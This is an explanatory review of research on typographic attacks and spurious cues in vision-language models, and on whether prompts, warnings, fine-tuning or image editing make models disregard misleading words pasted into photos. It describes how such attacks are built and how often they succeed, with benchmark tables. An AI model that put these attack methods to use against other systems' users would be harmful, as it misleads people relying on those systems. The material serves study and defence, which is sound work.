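# Does telling a multimodal model to ignore a cue change what it relies on?

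## What it means for a model to ignore a cue, and how to test it

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents and check whether an object is present in a scene. A cue is any feature of the input that can sway the answer. Some cues should not decide the answer, such as a stray word in the picture, a typical background or a person's apparent gender. The easiest remedy for an unwanted cue is an instruction-level fix, which changes only the prompt by telling the model to disregard the cue. To test whether this works, we first have to define what counts as disregarding a cue.

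Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Read or Ignore?*, pasted the words "Remote Control" onto a photo of a computer monitor and asked LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open VLM from 2023, about the object in it. The words misled the model. Researchers call this a typographic attack, which means placing misleading text in an image to change the model's answer. Suppose the user now adds "ignore any text in the image" and the model answers "computer monitor". One corrected answer doesn't show whether the words lost all their influence or just enough for the model to get this photo right. The longer prompt might also have changed the answer for a reason unrelated to the words.

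### How a picture becomes an answer

In most designs, a picture passes through a vision encoder, a projection and a language component. The vision encoder is a neural network that cuts the image into small square patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers representing what the patch contains and how it relates to its surroundings. The projection, often a small network, maps those vectors into the space that the language component uses for words. The language component is an ordinary language model. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) explains that in the LLaVA design, this model handles the image vectors as if they were text tokens, the word pieces that language models work on. Image and text then form one sequence, made up mostly of image tokens. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) counted about 2,305 image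 tokens for Qwen3-VL-8B, against about 65 for the question and system prompt combined.

The language component passes this sequence through a stack of layers (36 in Qwen3-VL-8B). In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position gather information from other positions. In most language models attention is causal, which means that a position can gather information only from itself and earlier positions. The last position can therefore draw on the whole sequence, and the model produces the first token of the answer from that position's vector.

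Training adjusts the weights to make the right answer more probable, so a model can come to use any feature that helps predict that answer, whether or not the cue is legitimate. A word on a package usually names what is inside, so a model that answers with the word will mostly be right. *FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of film-genre classifiers that rely on a poster's colour and typography because these correlate with genre in the training data. A cue is spurious if it correlates with the right answer in training but does not determine it. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2020) described the general pattern as shortcut learning, in which a model learns a rule that works well on data like its training data but fails when conditions change. The monitor with the wrong label is one such change. When a user types "ignore the text", the weights already link written words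 to answers, and the instruction has to counteract that link without changing the weights.

### Where an instruction can act

Most vision encoders never receive the prompt. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (Thirukovalluru, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes standard encoders as processing images without regard to the query, and *Steerable Visual Representations* (Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) states that in most designs text can operate only on the encoder's finished output. For the monitor photo, the encoder therefore produces the same vectors whether the user writes "ignore the text" or "read me the text". Such an encoder can pass on the written words for every question or suppress them for every question, but it is not capable of selective use, which means using a cue when the question calls for it and disregarding it otherwise.

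The instruction can take effect only in the language component, where causal attention makes its position matter. An instruction placed before the image can change the image tokens' vectors as they pass through the layers. An instruction placed after the image can change only how later positions, including the one that produces the answer, use those vectors, because image positions cannot attend to later text.

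Abhinandan and colleagues measured this in Qwen3-VL-8B, using a question as the text. They used cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, to compare each image token's vector with the vector for the same image shown alone. The average was 0.91 when the question came after the image, and that small shift came from the system prompt, which preceded the image. When the question came first, the average fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 in the most affected patches. So a rule such as "do not trust text in photos" can affect the image vectors only if it comes before the photo, as it does in the system prompt.

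Text-first prompts can lower accuracy, however. On NaturalBench, which gives credit for a group of linked questions only if every answer is right, the same model scored 27.0% with the question first and 35.1% with the image first. Four of the five open VLMs in the experiment lost accuracy this way, and Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, found losses of 6 to 26 points across three models and three other benchmarks. Gemma-3-27B was the exception among the five. Its language component lets image patches attend to one another in both directions, but it was also the largest model tested, so it is not yet clear which property protected it. Stating the question both before and after the image recovered most of the loss on most of the models.

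These experiments changed the position of a question, not of an instruction to ignore a cue. The causal mask argument applies to any text, but the accuracy figures may not carry over to such an instruction. Prompt order can also interact with a model's existing tendencies. In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) found that putting text first widened the gap between familiar and inverted game rules from 13.2 to 21.4 points when models answered directly.

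A minority of designs do let text influence which visual features the model extracts. *Query-adaptive Recurrent Tokenization* (2026) lists several, among them InstructBLIP, in which an intermediate module extracts features specific to the instruction. Thirukovalluru and colleagues built an encoder that takes in the query. It raised average scores on nine benchmarks by 1.5 points in a VLM with about one billion parameters and by 1.3 points in one with three billion. The effect can be far larger when the task depends on something inconspicuous. Ruthardt and colleagues added layers to a frozen encoder so that patch vectors could attend to a text prompt, then had it find other photos containing the same small object, such as a fruit bowl in a kitchen. Accuracy rose from 43.7% to 96.0%. It dropped by 48.3 points when the prompt named a wrong object, which is good evidence that the gain came from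 the content of the text.

Mao, Lin and Chu (2026) come closest to the monitor example in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*. They retrained an encoder to take an instruction together with the image and tested it on photos with a wrong class name pasted in the middle. Given "Ignoring text, what is the object?", it named the object correctly 51.48% of the time, against 48.31% for the ordinary encoder. When the task was to name the pasted word instead, it scored 38.99% against 10.48%. The ordinary encoder was neither retrained nor given an instruction, so the three-point gain on ignoring text doesn't measure the effect of the wording alone. Even with the instruction built into the encoding, the gain was much larger for naming the pasted word, at 28.5 points, than for ignoring it.

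### Answer, reliance and encoding

"The model ignored the text" can mean that its answer changed, that its reliance on the text changed, or that it no longer encodes the text. Cue reliance here means how much the answer changes when only the cue changes. A model encodes a cue if its internal vectors contain information about the cue.

An instruction can change a model's answer without changing how much the model relies on the cue. For example, an instruction might only make the model more reluctant to answer yes to "Is there a remote control in this photo?" The answer for the monitor photo then changes from wrong to right, as do some answers for photos without text, but the pasted words may matter as much as before.

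A model can also change what it relies on without changing its output. It may label an unaltered photo "computer monitor" because of the screen's shape or because of a brand name on the frame, and an instruction could shift it from the brand name to the shape while the label stays the same. *GUIDE* (Han, Chung and colleagues, 2026) builds on this distinction between controlling what a model outputs and controlling the evidence behind it.

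A cue can also remain in the vectors but have little effect on the answer. Waseda and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to resist misleading words, but their attention maps for the monitor photo still showed the model attending to "Remote Control" at layer 10, before attention moved to the monitor in later layers. That is one image, and attention is a rough guide to what a model uses. The prompt-order experiments, where the question serves as the cue, give stronger evidence. When the question came first, Abhinandan and colleagues found traces of it in the image vectors, yet blocking the answer position from attending to the question barely changed accuracy (up 0.4 points). The same block lowered accuracy by 5.6 points when the question came last.

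If no information about the cue reaches the language component, the answer cannot depend on it. However, that information can reach the language component without affecting the answer. An encoder that never receives the prompt encodes the pasted words whatever the user writes, so finding them in its output doesn't show that the instruction failed.

### Reliance as a gap between matched inputs

To measure reliance on a cue, testers compare a model's accuracy on at least two versions of the same input, one with the cue and one without. Suppose a model names the object correctly in 95% of plain photos and in 65% of the same photos with a misleading word pasted on. The tester then adds an instruction to ignore text.

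| | Plain photos | Misleading word | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 95% | 65% | 30 points |
| With instruction | 94% | 75% | 19 points |

The gap falls by 11 points, a little over a third of the word's effect. Reporting only that accuracy under attack rose by ten points would leave out the nearly two thirds that remains. Reporting only the gap can also mislead. An instruction that cut accuracy on plain photos to 75% and left accuracy under attack at 65% would shrink the gap to 10 points without improving accuracy on either kind of photo. Any report of such a test should therefore include both accuracies.

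Accuracy on plain photos is a poor measure of how much a model relies on a cue. The benchmark *SCAM* (2025) pairs photos of objects bearing a misleading handwritten note with clean copies. Two image-text matching models with the same architecture (ViT-B-16) but different training data scored almost the same on the clean copies, at 98.7% and 98.4%. With the notes in place, one fell to 69.2% and the other to 91.8%.

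The choice of the second version deserves care, because any edit to a picture may disturb a model. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, define reliance as

reliance = P(wrong answer | misleading edit) − P(wrong answer | control edit),

where the control edit resembles the misleading one but does not point to a wrong answer. For written text, the misleading edit pastes in a sentence denying that an object is there, and the control pastes in a sentence that agrees with the picture. For scene context, they erase an object, say the television from a living room, and ask whether it is present. The control keeps the same retouched photo and asks about some unrelated absent object. That subtracts the damage from retouching, and it also subtracts a model's general tendency to say yes, which would otherwise pass for reliance on the scene. On the two models where they tried placebo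 edits, these moved the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

A sentence that agrees with the photo may raise accuracy above what the model gets on the photo alone, so gaps from papers that use different baselines are not directly comparable. Agreeing sentences do catch a failure that plain photos miss, which is that a model told to ignore text might instead avoid whatever the text names. This avoidance looks like success when the label is misleading, but it produces an error when a real remote control is labelled "remote control", because the answer still depends on the words as much as before.

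Some evidence suggests that gaps from artificial edits carry over to real photographs. In nine models not used to design the score, Mohammad and Younis found a rank correlation of 0.93 between reliance on a digitally pasted word and the harm from real handwritten stickers. But reliance on text was a poor predictor of reliance on scene context (correlation −0.34 across 18 models, interval −0.76 to 0.20), so passing a test with pasted words doesn't show that a model would pass one with misleading backgrounds.

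Accuracy also misses shifts too small to change an answer. Han and colleagues use a finer measure, reliance sensitivity, which is the average absolute change in the log-probability of the output when the tester masks or corrupts one kind of evidence under a given instruction. Because it uses absolute values, it shows how strongly the evidence affects the output but not whether it helps or harms.

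Any test of an "ignore" instruction also needs a control on tasks where the cue is useful. A rule against trusting text in photos does harm if it stops the model from reading road signs. Waseda and colleagues built this control into their benchmark. For each scene, they ask about an object and about the writing, once on the clean photo and once with misleading text added, so the same photo tests both ignoring and reading. One defence they tried was a chain-of-thought prompt, which had the model reason in words, with attention to the visible objects, before answering. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were close to those in the invented example. Without the prompt, its accuracy on multiple-choice object questions was 96.9% on clean photos and 65.9% on photos with misleading text. With the prompt, it was 96.6% and 76.1%, so the gap shrank from 31.0 points to 20.5. But accuracy at reading text in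 clean photos fell from 84.6% to 71.4%.

### Looking inside the model

Comparing a model's results on matched inputs shows how it answers and whether it relies on the cue. Other methods are needed to tell whether the model still encodes the cue and where in the network the cue gains or loses influence.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the vectors it computes while producing an answer. To probe for the pasted words, researchers would collect activations from photos with and without "Remote Control" and train the classifier to tell them apart. If it succeeds on new photos, the activations contain the information in an accessible form, but the model may not use it. Failure is weaker evidence, because the information may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect.

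Activation patching tests whether a model's internal activations cause its answer. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies activations from one run into the other at a chosen layer, and checks whether the answer changes. Gupta and Gandelsman copied states from image-first runs into question-first runs. This had almost no effect in early layers but sharply restored accuracy within a narrow band of middle layers. The method can therefore show where a difference between two runs begins to affect the answer. It is less good at showing which information made the difference, because copying a vector transfers everything it encodes.

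Blocking attention, as in the experiment on question order, also gives causal evidence, but it can miss a cue's influence if the cue affects the answer by an indirect route that the block leaves open. Abhinandan and colleagues found that, with the question last, blocking the answer position's attention to the image did not reduce accuracy, probably because the needed information from the image had already passed through the question's tokens.

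Representation-level interventions change a model's internal activations or components without retraining the whole model. One of them, activation steering, adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. To weaken a cue, researchers often subtract the average difference between activations with the cue and without it. By steering late layers, Alam recovered part of the accuracy that models had lost on unfamiliar game rules. Such a result shows that the chosen direction can change answers, but not that the model was using that direction before the intervention. Adding a large enough vector can also damage unrelated abilities.

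Fine-tuning changes the model's weights through additional training. A popular form is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with W′ = W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, a rank-16 correction has 131,072 trainable numbers, less than 1% as many.

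Researchers can also use LoRA to locate where a VLM can learn a skill, by attaching it to some parts of the model and not others. Waseda and colleagues trained models on a mix of questions that required either ignoring text or reading it. With LoRA in the language component alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on object questions under attack rose from 65.9% to 98.5%, and it still read clean text with 83.2% accuracy. With LoRA in the vision encoder alone, its accuracy under attack was 62.3%, slightly worse than with no training. Encoder-only training improved LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 83.8%, but reduced its accuracy at reading clean text from 49.5% to 41.7%. The encoder never receives the question, so it has little basis for learning when to ignore text and when to read it.

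## Attack experiments with misleading words in images

In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues were the first to demonstrate a typographic attack, showing in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that a short word written on or near an object could change how CLIP classified the object. CLIP, which OpenAI released that year, matches images with captions and does not write answers. It is trained so that the vector its image encoder produces for a picture is close to the vector its text encoder produces for the matching caption. To classify a photo, a user supplies candidate captions, such as "an image of a cat" and "an image of a dog", and picks the one whose vector is closest to the photo's. LLaVA-1.5 and many other VLMs use CLIP's image encoder, so researchers expected them to share its weakness.

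Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, confirmed that misleading words in images can make a model answer incorrectly. They printed one wrong word on each of 1,570 pictures and asked multiple-choice questions about objects, colours, quantities and everyday knowledge. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 answered 87.3% of the questions correctly on plain pictures and 45.2% on the altered ones. On object recognition alone, its accuracy fell from 97.8% to 35.6%. Object recognition accuracy also fell as the word became easier to see, from 97.6% at 20% opacity to 50.8% at 60% and 39.6% at full opacity.

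### Early prompt defences

Cheng and colleagues found a way to protect CLIP from misleading words without changing its weights. When a photo of a cat had "dog" printed on it and the only captions available were "cat" and "dog", CLIP chose wrongly. They then added captions that described both the object and the printed word, such as one for a cat with the word "dog" written on it. On 500 photos, the longer list improved accuracy by 30% for the smaller of two CLIP models and 58% for the larger.

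The new caption mentions both the cat and the word "dog" in the photo, so it matches the photo better than a caption that mentions only one of them. The word still affects CLIP's choice, but it now counts in favour of a correct caption. This method doesn't tell CLIP to ignore the word, and it requires whoever writes the captions to know what the misleading word is. An instruction such as "ignore the text" names no particular word and adds no new answer, so it works only if the model can act on it. CLIP can't, because it would treat the instruction as more caption text to match.

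Cheng and colleagues also produced heat maps of the photo for each caption and concluded that the captions redirect the image encoder's attention. However, CLIP's image encoder never receives the captions, so the maps are better read as showing which parts of the photo support its match with each caption.

LLaVA-1.5 can follow instructions, so for this model the researchers changed the prompt. In one version, they told it to focus on visual aspects such as colours and shapes and to answer at once. In others, they told it to describe the picture before answering, and in the longest, they also told it to look again for details its first description had missed. They also tested these prompts with the words "unaffected by typographic texts" added, which is close to simply telling the model to ignore the text.

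| Prompt for LLaVA-1.5-13B | Plain pictures | Misleading word | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 87.3% | 45.2% | 42.1 points |
| Focus on visual aspects, answer at once | 88.6% | 57.0% | 31.6 points |
| The same, "unaffected by typographic texts" | 87.1% | 57.1% | 30.0 points |
| Describe the image, then answer | 93.4% | 69.3% | 24.1 points |
| The same, "unaffected by typographic texts" | 93.0% | 77.3% | 15.7 points |
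| Describe in detail twice, then answer | 92.3% | 74.0% | 18.3 points |
| The same, "unaffected by typographic texts" | 92.0% | 78.1% | 13.9 points |

When the model had to answer at once, the added words did not help. The accuracy gap between plain and attacked pictures shrank slightly, but only because accuracy on plain pictures fell. When the model described the picture first, the same words raised accuracy under attack by 8.0 points with the short description and by 4.1 points with the long one, and accuracy on plain pictures barely fell. The 8-point figure may overstate the benefit, because its baseline is the simplest of three description prompts, and the most detailed of the three reached 73.1% without the added words.

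An instruction can have more effect when the model describes the image before answering. The model writes the description after reading the instruction, and its final answer can then draw on the description as well as on the image vectors. The best prompt closed two thirds of the original gap, and most of that reduction came from having the model describe the image.

The results on LLaVA-1.6-13B fit this account. Telling it to focus on visual aspects and answer immediately barely reduced the gap, from 32.8 points to 32.4, while the double description cut it to 11.3. But Cheng and colleagues did not check whether any of these prompts made the models worse at reading text that a question asked about.

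### Photographed notes and larger language models

For *SCAM*, nine people took 1,162 photos of 660 kinds of object, each with a handwritten sticky note beside the object. The researchers then made a clean copy of each photo by covering the writing with the note's colour, and a synthetic copy by typing the same word back in. Typed words reduced VLMs' accuracy about as much as handwritten ones, which is further evidence that artificial edits are a reasonable stand-in for real handwriting.

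The three LLaVA-1.6 models in the benchmark all use the same CLIP encoder, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of the encoder from that of the language component. Used alone as a caption matcher, the encoder classified only 33.9% of the photos with notes correctly. The VLMs with 7 and 13 billion parameters scored about 58%, and the 34-billion version scored 84.9%. All three were at least 97.5% accurate on the clean copies. A stronger language component can evidently compensate for much of the encoder's vulnerability. Gemma 3 showed a similar jump, from 52.0% at 12 billion parameters to 81.7% at 27 billion. But larger models are not always more accurate, since Llama 3.2 Vision scored 71.0% with 90 billion. Of the commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 99.3% to 91.1% and GPT-4o from 99.5% to 96.8%, though both have since been superseded.

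These models received no warning about text. They were asked "What entity is depicted in the image?", with the object and the word on the note as the only two options. An appendix to *SCAM* covers a "safer" wording, but the paper still lists its reliance on simple prompts as a central limitation. The two-option format is also a drawback for testing defences, because a model that always rejected the written word would score 100%.

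### The same scene with two kinds of question

None of these experiments could detect a model that resisted misleading words by losing its ability to read. RIO-Bench, a benchmark by Waseda and colleagues, can detect this because it includes questions about both the objects and the writing in the same photo. Its photos come from TextVQA, a dataset of questions about writing in everyday scenes, and the object labels come from another dataset. The test set has 3,166 photos.

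In multiple-choice object questions, the model picks which of four objects is in the image, and the misleading word names one of the three wrong options. The hard version uses an option closely related to the right answer, such as "fire hydrant" on a photo of a traffic sign, and the easy version uses a less closely related one. For questions about text in the image, a language model makes up a plausible wrong answer, such as "300" when the signs in the photo show 617 and 619. Waseda and colleagues place this wrong answer away from the real text so that a person could still answer correctly.

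The six models tested were all open VLMs with between 2 and 13 billion parameters. Without a defence, misleading words opened a gap of 20 to 41 points on the multiple-choice object questions, and closely related ("hard") words lowered scores the most. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, scored 71.5% with easy words and 58.0% with hard ones.

The chain-of-thought prompt in RIO-Bench uses Cheng and colleagues' double description, then has the model answer the question. Waseda and colleagues say the description step explicitly ignores all text, but the wording they print never mentions text. Their experiment therefore tests reasoning centred on visible objects, and a simple instruction to ignore writing might do better or worse.

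| Model | Gap without prompt | Gap with prompt | Object accuracy under attack | Accuracy reading clean text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19.8 | 14.7 | 73.7% → 71.4% | 49.5% → 46.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 24.2 | 15.9 | 68.3% → 78.7% | 54.5% → 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.0 | 20.5 | 65.9% → 76.1% | 84.6% → 71.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.7 | 32.2 | 72.4% → 64.0% | 84.0% → 72.1% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 36.3 | 19.2 | 59.2% → 73.8% | 65.5% → 70.0% |
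| SmolVLM-2B | 40.8 | 34.5 | 51.3% → 57.6% | 72.3% → 71.1% |

The prompt made four of the six models more accurate under attack, by 6 to 15 points. Llama-3.2-Vision-11B is the clearest success. The gap between its accuracy on clean photos and its accuracy under attack fell by nearly half, and it also read clean text better. LLaVA-1.5-7B became less accurate both on clean photos, where it dropped from 93.5% to 86.1%, and under attack. Its gap shrank by five points only because its accuracy on clean photos fell more.

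On Qwen3-VL-8B, the newest of the six models, the prompt lowered accuracy under attack by 8.4 points and didn't change accuracy on clean photos. The loss appeared for easy, medium and hard words alike. With more than 3,000 photos, a difference of that size isn't sampling noise. The paper doesn't explain the drop. The model may have copied the misleading word into its description and then relied on the description, but nobody checked. When the same model named objects freely instead of choosing among options, the prompt slightly raised its score under attack, from 29.4 to 31.8, so the harm may be specific to multiple choice.

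With the prompt, both Qwen models scored about 12 or 13 points lower on reading clean text. This is unsurprising, since the prompt has the model describe colours and shapes first, even when the question is what number is on a sign. The loss was larger on other kinds of text. Across four benchmarks of diagrams, charts, documents and infographics, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average fell from 85.1% to 62.1%, and its score on documents alone fell from 94.4% to 56.7%. A user could avoid this loss by applying the prompt only to questions about objects, but a developer who put it in a system prompt could not, because it would then apply to every question.

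### Training to ignore text and training to choose

Waseda and colleagues compared the prompt with two kinds of fine-tuning. Each used LoRA and one pass over 16,000 examples, which took 2.5 hours on a single high-end processor for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The ignore-only version used only questions about objects in photos with misleading words. In the mixed version, half the examples were questions about the original writing in photos that also had a misleading phrase added.

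| Model | Objects under attack: untrained | Ignore-only | Mixed | Reading clean text: untrained | Ignore-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.7% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 49.5% | 30.3% | 53.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.3% | 97.6% | 97.0% | 54.5% | 15.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.9% | 99.0% | 98.5% | 84.6% | 80.9% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.4% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 84.0% | 68.5% | 84.1% |
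| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 59.2% | 98.8% | 98.6% | 65.5% | 58.5% | 81.3% |
| SmolVLM-2B | 51.3% | 94.9% | 93.3% | 72.3% | 35.4% | 68.9% |

Either kind of training nearly eliminated the gap on object questions, which no prompt came close to doing. But ignore-only training made the models worse at reading. When asked for the monitor's name in a photo of an iMac with "dell" pasted on it, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "computer monitor" after this training. Mixed training either improved reading accuracy or lowered it by no more than about 3.5 points. It also taught the models to find the right text among misleading text. On questions about writing in photos that also contained a misleading phrase, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.3%.

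Llama-3.2-Vision-11B's gain of nearly 16 points on clean text is probably also due to practice with the test's style of question and answer, since the mixed training examples come from the same question collection as the test.

The trained models may still be using the misleading word, despite their near-perfect scores. After mixed training, four of the six models scored slightly higher on photos with hard misleading words than on clean photos. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 99.2% with a hard word and 98.0% without one. Before training, hard words had lowered scores the most. The models may have learned to rule out whichever option is written in the photo. That would help with hard words, because they name the most plausible wrong option. But the models could also have done better only because they were trained on photos with hard words and not on clean ones.

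Results on Cheng and colleagues' pictures point towards the first explanation. Each question offered two choices, and the misleading word presumably named the wrong one. After mixed training, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 86.3% on plain pictures and 91.7% on pictures with misleading words. On the counting questions, it scored 75.8% and 87.1%. A wrong number printed on a picture cannot make the objects easier to count, but it can help a model that still relies on printed words and has learned to treat them as evidence against an answer rather than for it.

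Testing models on photos with correct labels pasted on would reveal this avoidance, but RIO-Bench doesn't include this test. The pasted text is also never the right answer in either half of the mixed training, so a model could learn to avoid text that looks pasted without learning to determine from the question when text is relevant.

However, avoiding the misleading word probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to name the objects in a photo without a list of options, its score under attack rose from 26.0 to 53.9 after mixed training, compared with 61.5 on clean photos. Avoiding the misleading word also helps on this task, because the score deducts credit for answers that resemble it. But to score 53.9, the model must also correctly name an object in more than half of the photos.

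The training also carried over unevenly to Cheng and colleagues' pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy with misleading words rose from 73.9% to 98.0% after training, compared with 86.7% with the prompt. LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy rose from 48.5% to 62.5% with mixed training, but to 73.3% with the prompt. On unfamiliar pictures, an instruction can therefore work better than training that scored almost perfectly on its own benchmark.

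Waseda and colleagues also varied which part of the model they trained on the mixed examples. Training only the language component worked well for both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. With this training, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 97.8% on objects under attack and 50.5% on clean text. Training the encoder as well raised the scores to 97.9% and 53.3%, a small gain in reading and almost none in resistance to misleading words.

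The failure of encoder-only training is less certain for Qwen2.5-VL-7B than for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Three of the Qwen model's four accuracies match the untrained model's to one decimal place, which suggests that training hardly changed the encoder, perhaps because the settings did not suit it. The LLaVA encoder clearly did change, since training it affected both how well the model resisted misleading words and how well it read text.

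### Warning the model or changing the word

Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, instead alter the text in the picture before the model answers. They first tested which features of misleading text lower accuracy. On 600 photos with misleading text, two VLMs averaged 57.1% accuracy, against 88.9% on the clean versions. Blurring the text, rotating it or changing its font or contrast raised the average only to 64.6%. Changing or removing its meaning, for instance by replacing "pen" with "object" or with nonsense letters, raised it to 86.6%. The models were therefore reacting to what the words meant, and the presence of lettering alone lowered accuracy only slightly.

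In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the misleading text with words that varied in whether they were relevant to the question and whether they fitted the picture. Words irrelevant to the question did little harm, whether or not they fitted the picture. If the question is about the colour of a cloth, for example, the name of a wrong colour can mislead the model, but an unrelated noun has little effect.

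The QuISE defence applies this finding without access to the model's weights. In that respect it differs from edits to CLIP's encoder, which depend on finding what *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) describes as a localised circuit for reading text. QuISE works as follows:

1. The VLM lists the text it sees and selects any that might influence its answer, while a separate text detector finds where that text is.
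2. Image-editing software makes two copies of the picture. In each, a different word, irrelevant to both the question and the scene, replaces the selected text.
3. The VLM answers the question on both copies. If the two answers agree, that answer stands. If they differ, the VLM's answer on the original picture stands.

Lu and colleagues compared QuISE with artifact-aware prompting, which Maan Qraitem and colleagues proposed in 2025. Unlike the prompt in RIO-Bench, this one directs the model's attention to text. The model first checks the picture for suspicious text or logos, then uses what it found when answering. The prompt is a warning rather than a plain instruction to ignore text, but it is closer to that instruction than a request to describe colours and shapes is. The table gives accuracy on *SCAM*'s handwritten notes and on misleading text that a VLM wrote to suit each picture.

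| Model | Handwritten notes: no defence | Warning | QuISE | VLM-written text: no defence | Warning | QuISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7% | 96.6% | 98.6% | 17.1% | 19.0% | 63.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9% | 86.9% | 98.7% | 11.3% | 14.4% | 54.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7% | 89.4% | 95.6% | 4.5% | 10.7% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 54.8% | 50.8% | 76.7% |

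The warning worked against handwritten notes on three of the four models, removing about two thirds of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors and half of InternVL3.5-8B's. It helped all four models when the misleading text was blended into the scene, and GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better with the warning (93.4%) than with QuISE (92.4%). The warning did very little against text that a VLM had written for the picture, and it made GPT-4.1-mini worse. Whether a warning works depends heavily on the misleading text, so a test with single words on sticky notes will overstate its effect.

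Lu and colleagues summarise each defence with two rates. The recovery rate is the share of answers the defence corrected, among those that the misleading text had turned from right to wrong. The harm rate is the share the defence made wrong, among those that were right despite the misleading text. QuISE recovered 67.9% to 75.0%, depending on the model, and harmed 0.5% to 1.1%. The warning recovered 18.8% to 29.2% and harmed 2.3% to 13.0%. The VLM-written texts make up more than half of the test cases, so they lower the warning's recovery rate.

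QuISE gives the model harmless words to read but doesn't change how much it relies on written words. Its low harm rate applies only to pictures with misleading text, and the model scores lower when the question is about the writing itself. On 1,000 such questions about clean photos, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 80.5% of its original score. Comparing the answers from two edited copies prevents a much larger loss, because a model that needs the missing text will often give two different answers, and QuISE then keeps the original answer. With a single edited copy and no comparison, the model kept only 40.5% of its score.

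## Tests with misleading backgrounds, objects and textures

A prompt can easily refer to a misleading word in a picture because the word is in one place, but other spurious cues are harder to point to. An umbrella on a sunny day may lead a model to answer that it is raining, and the person writing the prompt will rarely know in advance that the umbrella is the problem. Researchers have to find such cues before they can test whether an instruction helps.

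### Cues taken from real errors

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and collected its 11,225 errors. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 that a spurious cue might explain. Human reviewers accepted 194 of these and corrected the description of the cue where necessary.

To check that the cue caused the errors, the researchers built matched pictures. For each question, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without. In the umbrella example, the weather is sunny in both scenes but only one has an umbrella. An image generator made ten pictures from each description. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of three VLMs scored at least 30 points lower on the pictures with the cue.

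That left 124 spurious correlations. For each one, the benchmark, SpuriVerse, has one original picture, called the anchor, and ten synthetic pictures containing the cue. In 37% of cases, the most eye-catching object misleads the model. In another 33%, the cue is an object that usually accompanies something else, as when a model describes a person walking with ski poles as skiing.

None of the 15 VLMs tested scored as high on the anchors as random guessing (40.7%). The best two, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scored 37.9%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 29.0%. Scores on the synthetic pictures ranged from 23.4% to 51.5%. The models scored between 64.0% and 85.5% on ordinary questions drawn at random from the same benchmarks.

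The difference in scores between anchors and ordinary questions overstates cue reliance. GPT-4o had already got every anchor question wrong, so the anchors would be harder than average even if the cue had no effect. The synthetic pictures without the cue would make a fairer comparison, but Yang and colleagues used them only to select the questions.

### Three ways of asking

Yang and colleagues then tried three prompts on three of the models. With the plain prompt, they asked for an answer. With the step-by-step prompt, they asked the model to reason first. With the warning, they told the model that the picture might contain spurious features and asked it to describe them, then answer without relying on them.

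| Model and prompt | Anchors | Synthetic pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain | 16.1% | 42.9% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 25.0% | 48.4% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o, warning | 41.9% | 58.1% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, plain | 35.5% | 29.8% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, step by step | 33.1% | 38.2% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, warning | 50.0% | 52.5% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, plain | 37.9% | 41.8% | 70.2% |
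| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, step by step | 37.9% | 48.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, warning | 51.6% | 56.9% | 72.2% |

Reasoning alone raised all three models' scores on the synthetic pictures by 5 to 8 points, but on the anchors it helped only GPT-4o. The warning raised scores by 14 to 26 points on the anchors and by 15 to 23 on the synthetic pictures, while scores on ordinary questions changed by less than two points. Yang and colleagues call this a moderate improvement and doubt that prompting alone can solve the problem, since even the best score on the anchors was only 11 points above guessing. But the warning also roughly halved the gap between scores on synthetic pictures and ordinary questions for every model.

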